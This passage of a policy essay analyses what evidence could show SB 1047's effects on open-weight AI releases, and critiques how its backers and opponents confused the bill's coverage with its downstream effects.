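SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can observe how it would have affected open-weight releases. Developers' later release decisions show only how they behave under other conditions.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that open-source AI was the way forward. A year later, in a public letter about superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. SB 1047 was not in force, but if it had been, critics could easily have blamed it for the change. A decision to withhold a model after a law passes is therefore weak evidence that the law caused it.

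OpenAI, by contrast, published the weights of a model called gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It had opposed SB 1047, as Kohler notes. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the model for biology and cybersecurity tasks to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make it. SB 1047 would have required similar testing, so a company can do such testing and still publish a model's weights. But OpenAI reported about 2.1 million H100 hours of training, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour, so the release is weak evidence of how a company would treat a model that cost more than $100 million.

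Lofgren pointed to Europe, where Meta had just decided not to release an advanced model that could process images as well as text. Andreessen Horowitz cited the same decision, along with one by Apple. These cases make it credible that a company will withhold products from a place whose rules it dislikes, but they are poor comparisons with SB 1047. The article Andreessen Horowitz cited about Apple concerned the European Union's "big tech law", which deals with competition. Meta's dispute with European regulators that summer was about training on users' personal data, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

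Those duties are now a closer comparison to SB 1047 than SB 53 is, because they require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks even when they publish the weights. SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no shutdown requirement and no duty of reasonable care over modified copies. If open-weight releases continued unchanged under SB 53, that would not show that they would have continued under SB 1047.

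Some patterns would be better evidence of the law's effects than a count of releases. The law would be a likely cause if developers began publishing models just below a legal threshold and withholding those just above it, or if a company began to ban fine-tuning of its covered models only. A price rise would be stronger evidence if it began when the duties took effect and exempt competitors did not raise their prices.

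### How "affected" became "covered"

The Chamber of Commerce made both kinds of claim in one heading, saying that SB 1047 "is not limited to large developers" and that its impact "will flow downstream". The paragraph under that heading mentions startups that would lose the chance to build on the latest models, along with small businesses and academics that use AI. These examples support the second claim, but they don't show that these groups would have had a developer's duties, which is how most readers would understand the first.

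Andreessen Horowitz's August letter similarly puts its warning that startups could lose access to a model under the heading "SB 1047 creates new civil liability". Losing that access can ruin a company, but it does not make the company liable.

In a message attached to the *Open Letter*, William Wang, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, applied the same reasoning to universities. He wrote that the bill threatened teaching and research by "diverting resources away from core academic programs". He did not name a provision that would do this, and the university probably had no duties under the bill.

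Wiener made the opposite mistake by answering claims about effects with facts about coverage. In his reply to Lofgren, he wrote that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies" and that its cost threshold excluded the vast majority of developers. Lofgren had not claimed that the bill would cover small companies. He answered her point about shutdowns but did not directly address her prediction that liability for misuse would lead large developers to stop publishing their models.
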